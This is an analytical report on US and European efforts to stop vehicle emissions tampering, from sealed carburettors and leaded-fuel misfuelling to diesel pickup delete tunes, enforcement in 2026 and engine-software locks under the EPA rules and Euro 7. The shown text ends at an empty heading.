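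For Marschall's *Evaluation of sealed idle mixture adjustment on 1977 Buicks*, the agency examined 48 privately used cars, all with the same engine size and a four-barrel carburettor. It found cars by writing to owners and surveying car parks around Detroit, and ran the full federal emissions test at its Ann Arbor laboratory.

The agency concluded that the lead plugs effectively prevented adjustment of the mixture. Cars with sealed carburettors had average idle emissions similar to those of untampered conventional cars. The plastic limiter caps on conventional cars were often broken or missing, and cars in that condition had substantially higher emissions.

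This study compared sealed and unsealed versions of nearly the same product after three years of ordinary use, which makes it better evidence than anything available for mopeds. But 48 cars of one make is a small sample, and owners who had tampered may have been less willing to answer a letter from the EPA, though the car park survey may have reduced that problem. The plugs were also unusual in 1980, so most mechanics had little reason to learn how to remove them. That would change once every new car had something similar. The study therefore shows that a cheap seal can stop casual adjustment while such seals are rare, but not how well it works once mechanics are used to them.

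### What the tampering surveys counted

The EPA also ran a series of broader tampering surveys from 1978 to 1990. For the *Motor Vehicle Tampering Survey-1979* (1980), inspectors examined 2,499 vehicles. They classed 18.0% as tampered, meaning that someone had removed or disabled at least one control device. Another 46.5% were "arguably tampered", 2.2% were malfunctioning, and the remaining 33.3% had all their controls present and apparently working.

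Later surveys found similar or higher figures. In August 1984 the agency reported on 1,800 cars in six states, and more than a quarter of those from model years 1975 to 1983 had at least one altered control, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984). A later, larger survey of 4,426 cars and light trucks from model years 1975 to 1984 in 14 cities found obvious tampering in 22%, arguable tampering in 29% and malfunctions in 4%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Smog Control Abuse Cited* (November 1985).

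These surveys do not show whether tampering became more or less common. Too many cases were "arguably tampered", which meant that inspectors could not tell whether someone had done the damage on purpose. The rate rose from 18% to 22% if none of these cases were tampering, but fell from 64.5% to 51% if all of them were. The surveys are also hard to compare because they took place in different locations and covered cars of different ages.

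The tampering rates by model year that Johnson reproduces from the 1984 fieldwork do not isolate the effect of the carburettor rule. Cars built under the rule were also the newest on the road, so their owners had had the least time to tamper with them. In addition, many cars gained an oxygen sensor in the exhaust in 1981, along with a computer that continuously corrected the fuel supply. A low rate of bad mixture settings in these cars could be due to the seals, the cars' age or the electronics.

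Lorang, White and Brzezinski (1982) tested 1980 and 1981 models in use for *In-Use Emissions of 1980 and 1981 Passenger Cars*. They found that the new cars could keep their emissions low, but that defects, deterioration or tampering could still push emissions high. They concluded that inspection and maintenance programmes were a workable way of fixing such cars.

Such programmes were slow to arrive. The Clean Air Act banned tampering by garages, dealers and fleet operators but left tampering by private owners to the states. GAO's *EPA's Tampering and Fuel Switching Programs* (1979) advised that active federal enforcement would need a large staff and was probably impractical. Many states resisted inspections because car owners would have to pay for the repairs. By 1985, according to EPA Journal, 46 million vehicles were subject to inspection and maintenance requirements, but anti-tampering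 laws covered only about 11 million of them.

Maryland did more than most states to stop tampering. It checked cars during routine inspections and whenever they changed hands, and its police could also cite owners for tampering they saw on the road. Owners had to replace the missing parts as well as pay a fine. With a fine alone, they would have kept whatever they gained from the tampering.

### A narrow filler and a cheaper fuel

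The filler restrictor was a much cruder device than the carburettor seal. Federal rules required the spout on a leaded petrol pump to be at least 0.930 inches across and the spout on an unleaded pump to be no more than 0.840 inches, a difference of just over two millimetres. Cars with catalytic converters had a filler opening that admitted only the unleaded spout.

A driver might still try to hold the large nozzle against the opening and pour, so makers usually fitted a small spring-loaded door behind the opening, which the unleaded spout pushed open. If the spout did not go in, the door stayed shut, petrol pooled in front of it, and the pump's automatic cut-off stopped the flow. The EPA's *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives for Highway Use* (2002), a rule issued long after the device had lost its original purpose, describes this mechanism.

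Owners could alter the restrictor so that the larger nozzle fitted. Some service stations put small nozzles on their leaded pumps, so owners did not need to alter anything. The EPA sent inspectors to collect petrol from stations it suspected of this. The restrictor depended on the cooperation of every station in the country, and a station that cheated could sell more petrol.

An early count suggested that few drivers put leaded petrol in catalyst cars. Austin and Eichbauer (1980), in *Vehicle Misfueling in California During 1979*, found a misfuelling rate of about 1.6%, almost exclusively at self-service pumps. They estimated that this raised hydrocarbon emissions from the state's late-model cars by about 4%. About three-quarters of the misfuelled cars apparently ran on leaded petrol routinely.

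National figures were far higher than California's. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) reports that a 1983 EPA survey put misfuelling at about 15.5% of the vehicles that needed unleaded. The 14-city survey found 14%. Austin and Eichbauer studied refuelling in one state during a petrol shortage, while the EPA surveyed vehicles in several places, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that misfuelling had multiplied tenfold in four years. But Austin and Eichbauer had also warned that misfuelling tended to increase as cars aged and might depend on the price gap and on how easily owners could modify the filler neck.

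Roughly five out of six drivers used the right fuel. The restrictor presumably prevented mistakes and deterred some people who would otherwise have bought the cheaper leaded fuel. But no survey compared catalyst cars with and without restrictors, so the size of its effect is unknown.

The filler restrictor was weakest against drivers who regularly used the wrong fuel, because they had to alter the filler only once to save money on every tank. At a saving of seven cents a gallon, someone who bought 15 gallons a week saved about $55 a year. Even if defeating the restrictor cost $20, the savings would have covered that in under five months.

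### How misfuelling ended

Officials had considered various ways to change this calculation. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the government, weighed taxes and subsidies, a federal law against misfuelling, petrol rationing and even closing self-service stations. The EPA eventually took most of the lead out of leaded petrol.

Since 1982, the EPA had limited lead in leaded petrol to 1.1 grams per gallon. It had expected demand for leaded petrol to shrink as pre-1975 cars were scrapped, but misfuelling kept demand up, and leaded petrol still made up more than 40% of petrol sales in 1985. The agency cut the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986. With so little lead, refiners had to raise octane by more expensive means, and the EPA expected leaded petrol to lose its price advantage.

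The agency was not sure of this, because service stations used leaded petrol as their "fighting grade", the cheap product that drew customers in, and might keep its price low. Even 0.1 grams would harm a catalyst, though more slowly. Richard Wilson, who ran the EPA's Office of Mobile Sources, wrote in EPA Journal that a complete ban might be the only way to eliminate fuel switching and tampering.

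The EPA estimated that the new limit would cost refiners $608 million in 1986 and prevent only $222 million of damage from the exhaust of misfuelled cars. The case for it rested mainly on $600 million in benefits to children's health and $914 million in lower maintenance costs, since lead also fouled spark plugs and corroded exhausts. The EPA could justify removing the temptation to misfuel because leaded petrol did harm even in the cars designed for it.

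Little leaded petrol was then left on sale by the early 1990s. In its 2002 rule the EPA gave three likely reasons for the decline: most vehicles on the road had come to require unleaded, leaded petrol cost more to make and distribute as volumes shrank, and the agency had reduced the amount of lead allowed in it. Congress banned leaded petrol as a motor vehicle fuel from 1 January 1996.

In 1996 the EPA stopped requiring "unleaded fuel only" labels on new cars (EPA, 1996). It also stopped requiring the filler to make petrol pool, but it kept the narrow opening at the request of General Motors and several nozzle makers, because newer nozzles that captured petrol vapour needed it to fit properly. A driver could then have filled a new car from an old leaded nozzle with only minor inconvenience.

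Motorcycles provided a further check because most, lacking catalytic converters, had never had a filler restrictor. By 2001 a significant number of new models had converters, and in 2002 the EPA exempted these models from the filler rule. It had no evidence that riders of the many unrestricted motorcycles were using leaded petrol, which ordinary filling stations generally no longer sold.

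## Emissions controls removed from American diesel pickups

A driver who put leaded petrol in a car with a catalytic converter saved about a dollar a tank. The owner of a modern diesel pickup can gain much more by tampering, because the emissions controls cost money to maintain and a fault in them can slow the truck down. Removing them requires altered engine software. Few owners could write it themselves, but a few dozen companies sold it throughout the United States. The EPA pursued those companies and got a more reliable count of tampered vehicles from their sales records than it had from its earlier inspection surveys. In 2026 the federal government stopped bringing criminal cases against such companies.

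### What the controls do and why owners remove them

Diesel exhaust contains soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Modern diesel pickups limit them with three main systems. Exhaust gas recirculation sends some of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature so that less NOx forms. A particulate filter traps soot, and the engine periodically heats the filter to burn the soot off. Selective catalytic reduction converts much of the remaining NOx into nitrogen and water. It sprays a urea solution, sold as diesel exhaust fluid, into the hot exhaust, where the urea turns into ammonia. The ammonia then reacts with the NOx on a catalyst.

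The engine control unit manages all three systems, and onboard diagnostics monitor them through sensors. In *Testimony of Eric Schaeffer* (2025), a former head of civil enforcement at the EPA explained to Congress that if something goes wrong, a warning light comes on, and eventually the truck runs slower until someone repairs it.

The controls work well. The EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) puts the NOx emissions of a modern diesel pickup at 0.2 grams per mile, about a fiftieth of what was standard in the 1980s. Over the same period manufacturers more than doubled the trucks' standard power and torque.

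Owners remove the controls to save fuel, get more power, or avoid the cost and time of maintaining them. Owners also lose income when a truck is off the road, and the law against tampering may have made repairs slower. According to Overdrive's *EPA mandate*, manufacturers often cited that law as a reason to withhold diagnostic software from independent mechanics, so operators had to tow their vehicles or drive them unrepaired.

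Many owners probably removed controls that still worked, because they wanted more power or better fuel economy or hoped to avoid future trouble. The EPA estimated that about half of the tampered trucks in its records had lost their controls by the age of three, when most of the parts should still have been working. The ages are approximate because the agency inferred them from the date each tampering product was sold and the model years it fitted.

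### How a delete works

The trade calls the removal of emissions controls a "delete". If an owner only replaced the filter and catalyst with a plain pipe, the sensors would detect the missing parts, and the truck would soon show a warning light and run slowly. The owner therefore also needs a delete tune, a file that replaces the engine's original settings so that the engine runs without the missing hardware and the diagnostics no longer report a fault. A device called a tuner loads the file into the engine control unit, which has its own locks.

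EPA tests found that changing the software with a tuner could triple NOx emissions even when the hardware stayed in place. With all the controls removed or disabled, NOx rose to between 30 and 300 times the normal level, and particulates to between 15 and 40 times, depending on how the testers drove the truck.

Writing a delete tune takes a detailed understanding of the engine's software, but someone with very little can install one. The EPA identified 32 tune manufacturers with a total of 57 product lines. Other companies made the replacement pipes and the parts that disable exhaust gas recirculation, and online dealers and repair shops resold the products.

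Some sellers disabled trucks' monitoring software remotely. *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) describes one business that charged up to $4,500 per truck and took in $4.3 million over two years, which implies that it altered at least 950 trucks. The prosecutor said the owner had worked from home.

The tune makers also locked their products to stop customers from sharing them. A buyer typically had to supply the truck's identification number to unlock the software, which then worked on only one vehicle at a time. Each additional truck usually required another purchase, which the seller recorded.

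### What the sales records showed

The EPA's Air Enforcement Division analysed sales records that investigators had gathered from 26 companies over about five years. It considered only pickups with a maximum loaded weight of 8,500 to 14,000 pounds (about 3.9 to 6.4 tonnes), and only full deletes, in which the owner removed or disabled all the emissions hardware. It counted each delete tune or tuner sold as one truck.

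The agency used the records to confirm 352,109 deleted trucks from 2009 to 2019. For some products, it had sales figures from distributors but not from the manufacturer, and did not know what share of total sales those distributors had made. It assumed 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on how many other sellers offered the product, and scaled the figures up. For example, if a distributor had sold 1,000 tunes and the assumed share was 50%, the agency counted 2,000 trucks. This raised the total to 557,478, more than a third of which comes from assumptions about missing sales.

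The total equals about 15% of the 3.8 million such pickups from model year 2003 or later registered in the United States in 2016. Those are roughly the pickups that manufacturers had certified with these controls. The confirmed sales alone equal about 9%.

The EPA stressed that it was describing only the trucks in its own investigations, not estimating how common tampering was nationally. The true number could well be higher, because the agency had no sales data for 12 of the 57 product lines and left out partial tampering, and some companies kept their dealings out of their records. But some buyers may never have installed their tune, or may have moved a tuner to another truck, and the 2016 registrations leave out trucks sold in the next three years. The 15% figure is a useful indication of scale, but Schaeffer left out the agency's caveat when telling Congress that the EPA estimated 15%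 of diesel trucks had disabled controls.

The EPA also calculated that the tampered trucks would emit an extra 570,000 tons of NOx and 5,000 tons of particulates over the rest of their working lives. The extra NOx was equivalent to adding more than nine million untampered diesel pickups to the road. Schaeffer misread this estimate, testifying that the trucks had already released the 570,000 tons by 2019.

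Tampering with a truck did more harm as emissions standards became stricter. The newest trucks, which had selective catalytic reduction, made up 37% of the trucks whose controls were removed but accounted for 58% of the extra NOx. Each would emit about 1.6 extra tons, compared with less than a quarter of a ton for a truck from 2003 to 2006, which was much dirtier before the tampering.

Invoices from 18 enforcement cases showed that the sellers had customers in every state and in about 83% of counties. The estimated share of registered diesel pickups whose owners had removed the emissions controls ranged from 1.8% in California to 18.6% in North Dakota. California requires state approval for many aftermarket parts, which may have kept its share low. But the estimates are based on customers' addresses, so California's would also be low if sellers avoided shipping there or if Californians bought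 their parts elsewhere.

### Two bans and a preference for suppliers

Section 203(a)(3) of the Clean Air Act prohibits anyone from knowingly removing a vehicle's emissions controls, or making them inoperative, after the vehicle is sold. It also bans the trade in products used to do this. The tampering ban now covers private owners, whom the act left to the states in the 1970s.

The section also forbids anyone to make, sell, offer or install a part if "a principal effect" is to defeat an emissions control and the person knows, or should know, that buyers will use it that way. A seller therefore can't escape liability just by claiming ignorance. The dealers who supplied Europe's moped tuners in 2003 faced no comparable European ban.

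The act lets a mechanic disable a control to repair it, as long as the control works properly afterwards. In 2020 the EPA set the maximum civil penalty at $4,819 for each defeat device. The maximum for each act of tampering was also $4,819 for an individual, but $48,192 for a manufacturer or dealer.

The EPA concentrated on manufacturers, sellers, repair shops that routinely performed deletes, and companies that tampered with their own fleets. Evan Belser, the deputy director of its Air Enforcement Division, encouraged states to reduce demand by enforcing their own laws, many of which ban driving or selling a tampered vehicle. This division of labour made sense because 28 tune makers accounted for all 557,478 trucks in the study. Closing one supplier could prevent thousands of deletes, far more than the single truck corrected by catching an owner.

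### What enforcement achieved

In 2019, the EPA made aftermarket defeat devices a national enforcement priority for fiscal years 2020 to 2023. Over that period it concluded 172 civil cases with penalties of $55.5 million, according to the EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*. Seventeen criminal cases brought $5.6 million in penalties and a combined 54 months of imprisonment. Settlements could also require companies to stop selling the devices.

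The penalties were small relative to the number of violations. *Response to the Office of Inspector General Report* (Starfield, 2023) counts more than 130 cases in the first three years, covering over 539,000 violations, with $49.5 million in penalties. That is about $92 per violation, although the legal maximum was several thousand dollars. Some violations probably involved cheap parts, but a company that charged thousands of dollars for a delete could afford a penalty of that size.

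Starfield, then the EPA's acting head of enforcement, was replying to the agency's internal watchdog, the Inspector General. The Inspector General had concluded in January 2023 that the EPA was not on track to meet the initiative's goals. Six measures in the EPA's plan were too vague to track consistently, and the plan did not allow for disruptions such as the pandemic. States lacked data and training, and struggled to get credit under federal air-quality rules for inspecting diesel vehicles. The Inspector General also asked the EPA to tie its targets to known rates of compliance, which would have shown whether tampering was falling.

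The EPA promised guidance and training, and Starfield complained that the Inspector General had overlooked the initiative's successes. To measure results, the agency committed only to comparing the pollution its enforcement prevented each year with the previous year's figure. That figure could rise because the EPA brought more cases, even if just as many owners were deleting their controls. The agency had shown that it could find suppliers and make them pay, but not that fewer trucks were losing their controls.

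Before the Inspector General reported, the EPA had proposed ending the initiative's priority status after fiscal year 2023, arguing that it had made significant progress, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Another OIG Fly in EPA's Ointment*. SEMA, the aftermarket industry's trade association, and 13 members of Congress from both parties supported the proposal, and the priority status ended that year.

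### When the manufacturer cheats

Manufacturers have fitted defeat devices too, and regulators have been much more successful at making them undo the damage. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine plus $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*.

In January 2024 the EPA (2024) announced that the engine maker Cummins had agreed to pay a $1.675 billion civil penalty in a settlement, the largest such penalty in Clean Air Act history. The government alleged that more than 630,000 Ram pickups from model years 2013 to 2019 had software that helped them pass the official test but weakened their emissions controls in normal driving. The EPA found the software by testing trucks in ways that differed from the standard test but resembled normal driving.

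The penalty was roughly $2,700 per truck, about 29 times what the EPA collected per violation from aftermarket suppliers. Cummins also had to repair at least 85% of the trucks within three years, which required only new software. It had to offset the excess NOx too, partly by paying to replace 27 old locomotive engines.

No supplier of delete tunes could have carried out such a recall, because the owners had chosen the change and many had thrown away the parts needed to reverse it. Cummins knew which trucks had its engines, had a dealer network and could afford the work. A duty on manufacturers is most useful when the manufacturer is at fault, because the company that caused the problem can then also fix it.

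The EPA may have somewhat overestimated the pollution added by deletes. Some of the pickups in its study may have been the Ram models from the Cummins case, which emitted more NOx than their certified level even before their owners removed the controls.

### The federal retreat of 2026

In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for disabling emissions controls on trucks. On 21 January 2026 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered federal prosecutors to stop bringing criminal charges over defeat devices and to drop pending cases. CBS News reported that the order could affect more than a dozen prosecutions and more than 20 investigations.

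Blanche's order relied on a disputed reading of the Clean Air Act. The act makes it a crime to tamper with a monitoring device it requires, and prosecutors had argued that this covered onboard diagnostics. Tracy Coiteux, a repair shop owner appealing a conviction, argued that the act did not require anyone to maintain the diagnostic software, so tampering with it could only be a civil offence. The EPA's career lawyers disagreed with that argument. Three district courts had rejected a related one, that the provision did not apply because onboard diagnostics do not measure emissions directly. The government then dropped the Coiteux case before the appeals court ruled.

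The Justice Department gave other reasons in public. In a statement quoted in *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’* (Guillén, 2026), it said it wanted to use its resources efficiently and avoid "overcriminalization". It also said it would still bring civil cases "when appropriate".

In February, the EPA issued guidance on repairing farm machinery and other off-road diesel equipment. At John Deere's request, the agency confirmed that mechanics may temporarily override emissions controls, according to CDLLife's *Feds affirm ‘right to repair’ non-road diesel equipment for farmers and owners*. The mechanic must restore the certified settings before the machine goes back to work.

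On 29 June Trump extended the campaign to road vehicles, saying that the authorities "were arresting people for fixing their car", as Marquette (2026) reports in *Trump directs rollback of emissions penalties for those who fix cars*. The memorandum he signed that day, the White House's *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix*, gave the EPA 30 days to clarify which repairs owners could make. It also directed the agency to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to return their own vehicles to their original condition, a description that does not fit someone who removes emissions controls.

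Two days later the EPA (2026) wrote to manufacturers that anyone may take a vehicle out of its certified configuration to repair it, provided they restore it before it returns to service. It reminded them that they must give independent shops and owners the same service information they give their own dealers, and must offer their diagnostic tools for sale. Manufacturers do not have to disclose their software code. The letter created no new legal obligations.

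On the same day, the EPA (2026) accepted SEMA's testing programme as evidence that an aftermarket part does not increase emissions. Trump had complained in his memorandum that California ran the only recognised programme and took well over a year to approve a part. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026) notes that the EPA has long had its own voluntary programme for light vehicles, and that California says its average approval time is 90 days. The firm concluded that the memorandum and the letters had changed little, because the EPA has accepted since 1974 that a repair is not tampering if the mechanic has a reasonable basis for believing that it won't increase emissions.

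In early July Trump pardoned nine more people. One of them, the owner of the $4.3 million remote business, had been sentenced to four months in prison and a $25,000 fine. Trump blamed the previous administration for the prosecutions, but Hughes (2026) points out in *President Trump Pardons 9 More Diesel Tuners Convicted Of Violating The Clean Air Act* that most of the investigations and convictions had taken place at least partly under Trump.

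### Repair and removal

The administration had a reasonable complaint about repairs. Manufacturers had used an environmental law to justify keeping diagnostic tools from independent mechanics, but a farmer whose tractor stops during the harvest needs it working that day. If removing the emissions controls is the only quick way to get a machine running, some owners will have it done, so better access to tools and information could reduce tampering.

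But that is a weak argument for ending the prosecutions. The law already allowed genuine repairs, and the pending cases concerned people accused of selling defeat devices. Schaeffer argued that it makes no sense to require emissions controls if owners can remove them as soon as they leave the dealer, and that tolerating removal is unfair to the majority who keep theirs. According to a health advocate cited by Reichley, medium and heavy trucks make up 6% of vehicles but produce 59% of the NOx from road traffic.

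Another defence of the new policy is that civil penalties are enough. National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) calculates that criminal cases were only about 9% of the total during the EPA's initiative. But a business can pass the cost of fines on to its customers, which it can't do with a prison sentence.

Deletes remain illegal under section 203(a)(3), and the government can still seek civil penalties. Prosecutors may also bring criminal charges when a case involves other crimes, such as smuggling. The act's five-year time limit means a later administration could prosecute some of today's sellers. Many states have their own bans, and some have increased enforcement. It is less clear how often the federal government will bring civil cases, because the Justice Department has lost staff and the EPA referred fewer cases to it in 2025.

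In July 2026 the EPA also proposed to weaken one of the controls, as Wolfe (2026) reported in *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*. A truck can run without diesel exhaust fluid, so its software normally cuts engine power when the fluid runs out, a measure the industry calls a derate. The proposal would abolish these derates, which truckers and farmers dislike partly because a faulty sensor or pump can trigger them even when the fluid tank is full.

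Environmental groups objected that nothing else would reliably make drivers refill the tank. *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), which NRDC submitted with seven other organisations, calculates that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, NOx emissions from 2027 to 2055 would rise by 2.4 to 4.3 million tons. The 2% is an assumption, but a driver could stop buying the fluid without paying for a delete or altering anything. But abolishing derates would also remove one reason to buy a delete, and owners who kept their hardware could start using the fluid again. Neither side has good evidence on which effect would be larger.

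The rule was still not final in mid-November, according to Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026). On 1 December, eleven Republican senators were pressing the EPA to settle its diesel truck rules by 15 December, according to AutoSpies' *Eleven GOP Senators Lean On Trump's EPA To Lock In Diesel Truck* (2026).

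## Engine chip tuning and locks on engine software

The companies that sold delete tunes for American pickups first had to get past the locks on the trucks' engine control units. Makers have been strengthening these locks on cars, pickups, lorries and tractors for about thirty years, and tuners have kept finding ways round them. Regulators in America and Europe now treat locking the engine control unit as part of the manufacturer's duty. The newest version of that duty, in the European emissions standard Euro 7, began to apply on 29 November 2026.

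### Tables in memory

An engine control unit sets the amount and timing of fuel injection many times a second. It takes most of these settings from tables that the maker's engineers filled in during testing, which tuners call maps. A simple map has engine speed along one side and load, meaning how hard the engine is working, along the other. Each cell holds a value, such as how early the spark should fire. The unit interpolates between cells, so if the map gives 20 degrees at 2,000 revolutions per minute and 24 degrees at 3,000, the engine gets 22 degrees at 2,500.

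Other maps cap the engine's torque or set how much exhaust gas to recirculate. A tuner who knows where a map sits in memory can change the engine's behaviour by editing the map's numbers, without rewriting the program that reads them. Tuners can often gain some power this way, because makers leave a margin for poor fuel and hot weather, and sometimes sell one engine in several versions that differ mainly in their software.

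In the 1980s, makers usually stored the maps on a separate memory chip that a mechanic could often unplug. A tuner copied the chip's contents, changed some numbers and wrote the result to a new chip, which is why people still call the trade chip tuning. Makers later switched to flash memory, which the control unit can erase and rewrite in place. This let dealers correct software faults through the diagnostic port, a socket usually under the dashboard.

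Tuners used the same port, so owners no longer had to open the control unit. Owners could also have the original file restored before an inspection, much as moped riders refitted their legal exhausts.

### Locks and ways round them

The simplest protection is a checksum. The control unit adds up the values in its memory, or combines them by a more complex formula, and compares the result with a stored total. If a tuner raises one value by five and changes nothing else, the totals no longer match and the engine may not start. Checksums mainly catch accidental corruption. A tuner who knows the formula can correct the total, and tuning software does this automatically.

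Makers then added passwords. In a common version, the control unit sends a random number to the tool plugged into the port and accepts new software only if the tool returns the right answer. The tool calculates the answer with a secret formula. But every dealer's tool has to contain that formula or be able to get the answer, so the secret can leak from any of thousands of workshops.

Digital signatures avoid this weakness. The maker signs each software file with a private key it keeps secret, and the control unit checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key can verify a signature but can't create one, so a tuner who takes the control unit apart can't use what's inside to sign an altered map. The tuner has to find a flaw in the check or obtain the private key. The control unit must also refuse unsigned software, which the vehicle maker can ensure because it chooses the unit.

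Some control units also record how many times someone has rewritten them, or report a number calculated from the installed software. A dealer can compare that number with the maker's list and refuse a warranty claim if it doesn't match. Such records make tuning riskier and help inspectors who know what to look for, but they don't prevent it.

If the port is locked, a specialist may be able to open the control unit and connect directly to its circuits. This takes more skill and can ruin the unit. But owners can post the unit to a workshop, so the extra difficulty falls mostly on a few businesses.

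Other methods leave the software unchanged, so a signature check cannot detect them. An add-on box can sit between a sensor and the control unit and alter the reading, as some moped devices already did in 2003. On a diesel engine, for example, the box may report a lower fuel pressure than the actual one, and the control unit responds by raising the pressure. To detect this, the control unit has to cross-check its sensors, as some e-bikes do, or the sensor has to authenticate its messages.

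The urea emulator works in a similar way. On many lorries, a separate controller manages the urea system and reports to the engine over the vehicle's internal network. An emulator sends false messages that the tank is full and the system is working, so the engine keeps full power while the lorry uses no urea.

Tuners can get the same result by reprogramming the engine. Allen Schaeffer (2023), who heads an engine makers' association, told Maryland legislators that businesses were selling this service to farmers. At the prices in the testimony, filling a large tractor's urea tank cost roughly $50 to $100.

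### American rules on engine software

Regulators asked carmakers to protect engine computers well before Euro 7. From about 2000, European rules required a car's emissions computer to have features that deter modification, and makers that used rewritable memory had to deter unauthorised reprogramming. California's diagnostic rules of the 1990s had similar wording. According to CounselStack, the federal seal test began with carburettors and later covered onboard computers too. However, its resin coating for circuit boards does not protect the diagnostic port.

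The EPA dealt with software more directly in 2023, in a rule for heavy vehicles and many off-road engines that applies from model year 2027. The rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Applicability and Miscellaneous Provisions* (2025), keeps the carburettor rule's principle that an engine must meet the standards at every setting someone could practically choose. The EPA may test a heavy vehicle at any of those settings, according to J. J. Keller's *Other requirements*.

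The rule lists the maps that tuners most want to change, including those for fuel injection, spark timing, exhaust gas recirculation and urea flow. If anyone could switch off a truck's exhaust gas recirculation in software, the truck would have to meet the NOx standard with it off. Few engines could do that, so in practice the maker has to lock the software.

The rule sets time and cost limits for mechanical settings, like the old half hour and $20. On most truck engines, a setting counts as adjustable if a qualified mechanic can change it within 60 minutes, using ordinary tools and no more than $60 in parts. For engines of 30 kilowatts or less, the limits are 15 minutes and $30. The EPA considers drilling through a plug an extraordinary measure, so it ignores that possibility however quickly a mechanic could do it.

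The rule sets no time or cost limit for software. A setting counts as adjustable if an experienced mechanic can change it with any available tools, including devices that alter computer code. But under the next sentence of the rule, a setting is not adjustable if the maker restricts access with a password or encryption and keeps the passwords and keys from spreading. The two sentences conflict as soon as a company sells a device that gets past the password. The maker and the EPA could then disagree about whether the setting is adjustable, with the maker citing its encryption and the EPA citing the device.

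Other provisions suggest that a password alone may not be enough. The EPA may buy engines and inspect them with any available code-altering device. If it learns that people can in fact change a setting, it can reconsider the maker's statements when certifying a later model year. It can also require the maker to treat as a defect a setting that the maker should have declared. The 2027 models are too new to show whether the agency will use these powers or whether the rule reduces tampering.

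### What Euro 7 requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), known as Euro 7, defines tampering as disabling or modifying certain systems, including their software and data, so that the vehicle no longer complies. A tune that keeps the vehicle compliant is therefore not tampering. The regulation protects ten systems, among them the engine control unit, the pollution controls, the odometer, the battery and the diagnostics.

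Makers must minimise vulnerabilities to tampering in these systems. They must prevent exploitation "to the fullest extent possible", judged by the best knowledge available at type approval. If someone finds a vulnerability later, the maker must take all possible measures to remove it, by a software update or other means. The moped rules of 1997 had no such continuing duty, which a maker could hardly have met when the lock was a steel sleeve. A separate article forbids businesses such as dealers and repairers from tampering, but it does not mention private owners.

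The duty now covers new types of car and van, according to Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026). Makers can keep selling types approved under the older rules until 29 November 2027, when every new car and van has to comply. Under the 2024 regulation, the duty applies to new types of lorry and bus from 29 May 2028, and to all new lorries and buses from 29 May 2029. Small manufacturers have until July 2030 for cars and vans, and July 2031 for heavier vehicles. Urea emulators are mainly a problem on lorries, so the vehicles that most need the new rules won't have to meet them until 2028 at the earliest.

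Euro 7 also requires onboard monitoring, which measures or estimates a vehicle's emissions as it drives. According to the European Union's detailed rules for cars and vans (2025), sensors can now estimate NOx continuously, while monitoring particulates requires checking whether the filter is intact. The system has to detect emissions of at least 2.5 times the limit. It then warns the driver and uses standard methods to pressure them to get the vehicle repaired, but it must let the vehicle finish its trip.

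Onboard monitoring could catch an emulator that a signature check would miss, because it measures exhaust emissions. Tampering can target the monitor too, so it is one of the ten protected systems. The monitor sends data over the air anonymously, so authorities can tell which vehicle models have a problem but not which owners to visit. An inspector can read an individual vehicle's data through the diagnostic port.

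### Who checks the locks

For anti-tampering, Euro 7 requires a manufacturer seeking approval for a vehicle to submit only a signed declaration and documents. No one tries to tamper with the vehicle at that stage, and Euro 7 requires no anti-tampering test at the factory or in routine checks on vehicles in use.

For cars and vans, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025) sets out what the documents must show. The maker complies if the vehicle meets a United Nations regulation on cyber security and the maker's own risk assessment covers a list of threats, including tools that reprogram the control unit, access to its circuits, emulators and altered sensor signals. The regulation gives examples of defences for each threat, such as signed updates, hardware that shows if it has been opened, and checks on whether a signal is plausible. The approval authority then judges whether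 the assessment is good enough.

Cyber security usually protects an owner against outsiders, but a tuner has the owner's permission, the vehicle in the workshop and as much time as the job needs. The Commission's list of threats partly accounts for this, but a risk assessment shows only that the maker considered an attack and chose a defence.

Real attacks are tried later, during market surveillance, when national authorities must regularly test whether the protection is sufficient. They start with car models for which effective tampering products are widely available, and they can buy such a product and install it. They measure the car's emissions, carry out the attack, drive the car for a while if it takes time to detect the tampering, and measure again.

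The car passes if its emissions don't rise substantially, or if they do and the car detects the tampering. A rise is substantial if it is larger than the legal limit itself and takes emissions above the threshold for the diagnostic warning.

A diesel car is allowed to emit up to 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. Suppose one emits 60 before the attack and 300 afterwards, which is 3.75 times the limit. The car passes if its monitor reports an error and the highest level of tampering detection. If the monitor reports an error but a lower detection level, the authority investigates and the maker has to propose a fix. If the monitor reports no error, the car fails. Had emissions risen only to 130, the car would have passed even if its monitor had detected nothing, although 130 is well over the limit.

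Counting detection as a pass is realistic, because no maker can promise to keep every determined workshop out of the engine software. But detection reduces pollution only if someone acts on it. An owner who paid for a tune may ignore a warning light, and the workshop that did the tuning will probably try to disable the light.

After a failed test, the authority orders a correction, preferably an over-the-air update, but a maker that shows no fix is technically feasible doesn't have to provide one. The authorities then consider asking for better protection in future models. This exception is reasonable for a car whose computer is too old for a new defence, but it leaves the weakness in cars already on the road.

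The regulation does not specify how many vehicle models each country must attack. Euro 7 first applied to new types at the end of November 2026, when no authority could yet have had results from cars in ordinary use, so nothing is known about how well the tests work.

### What the counts show

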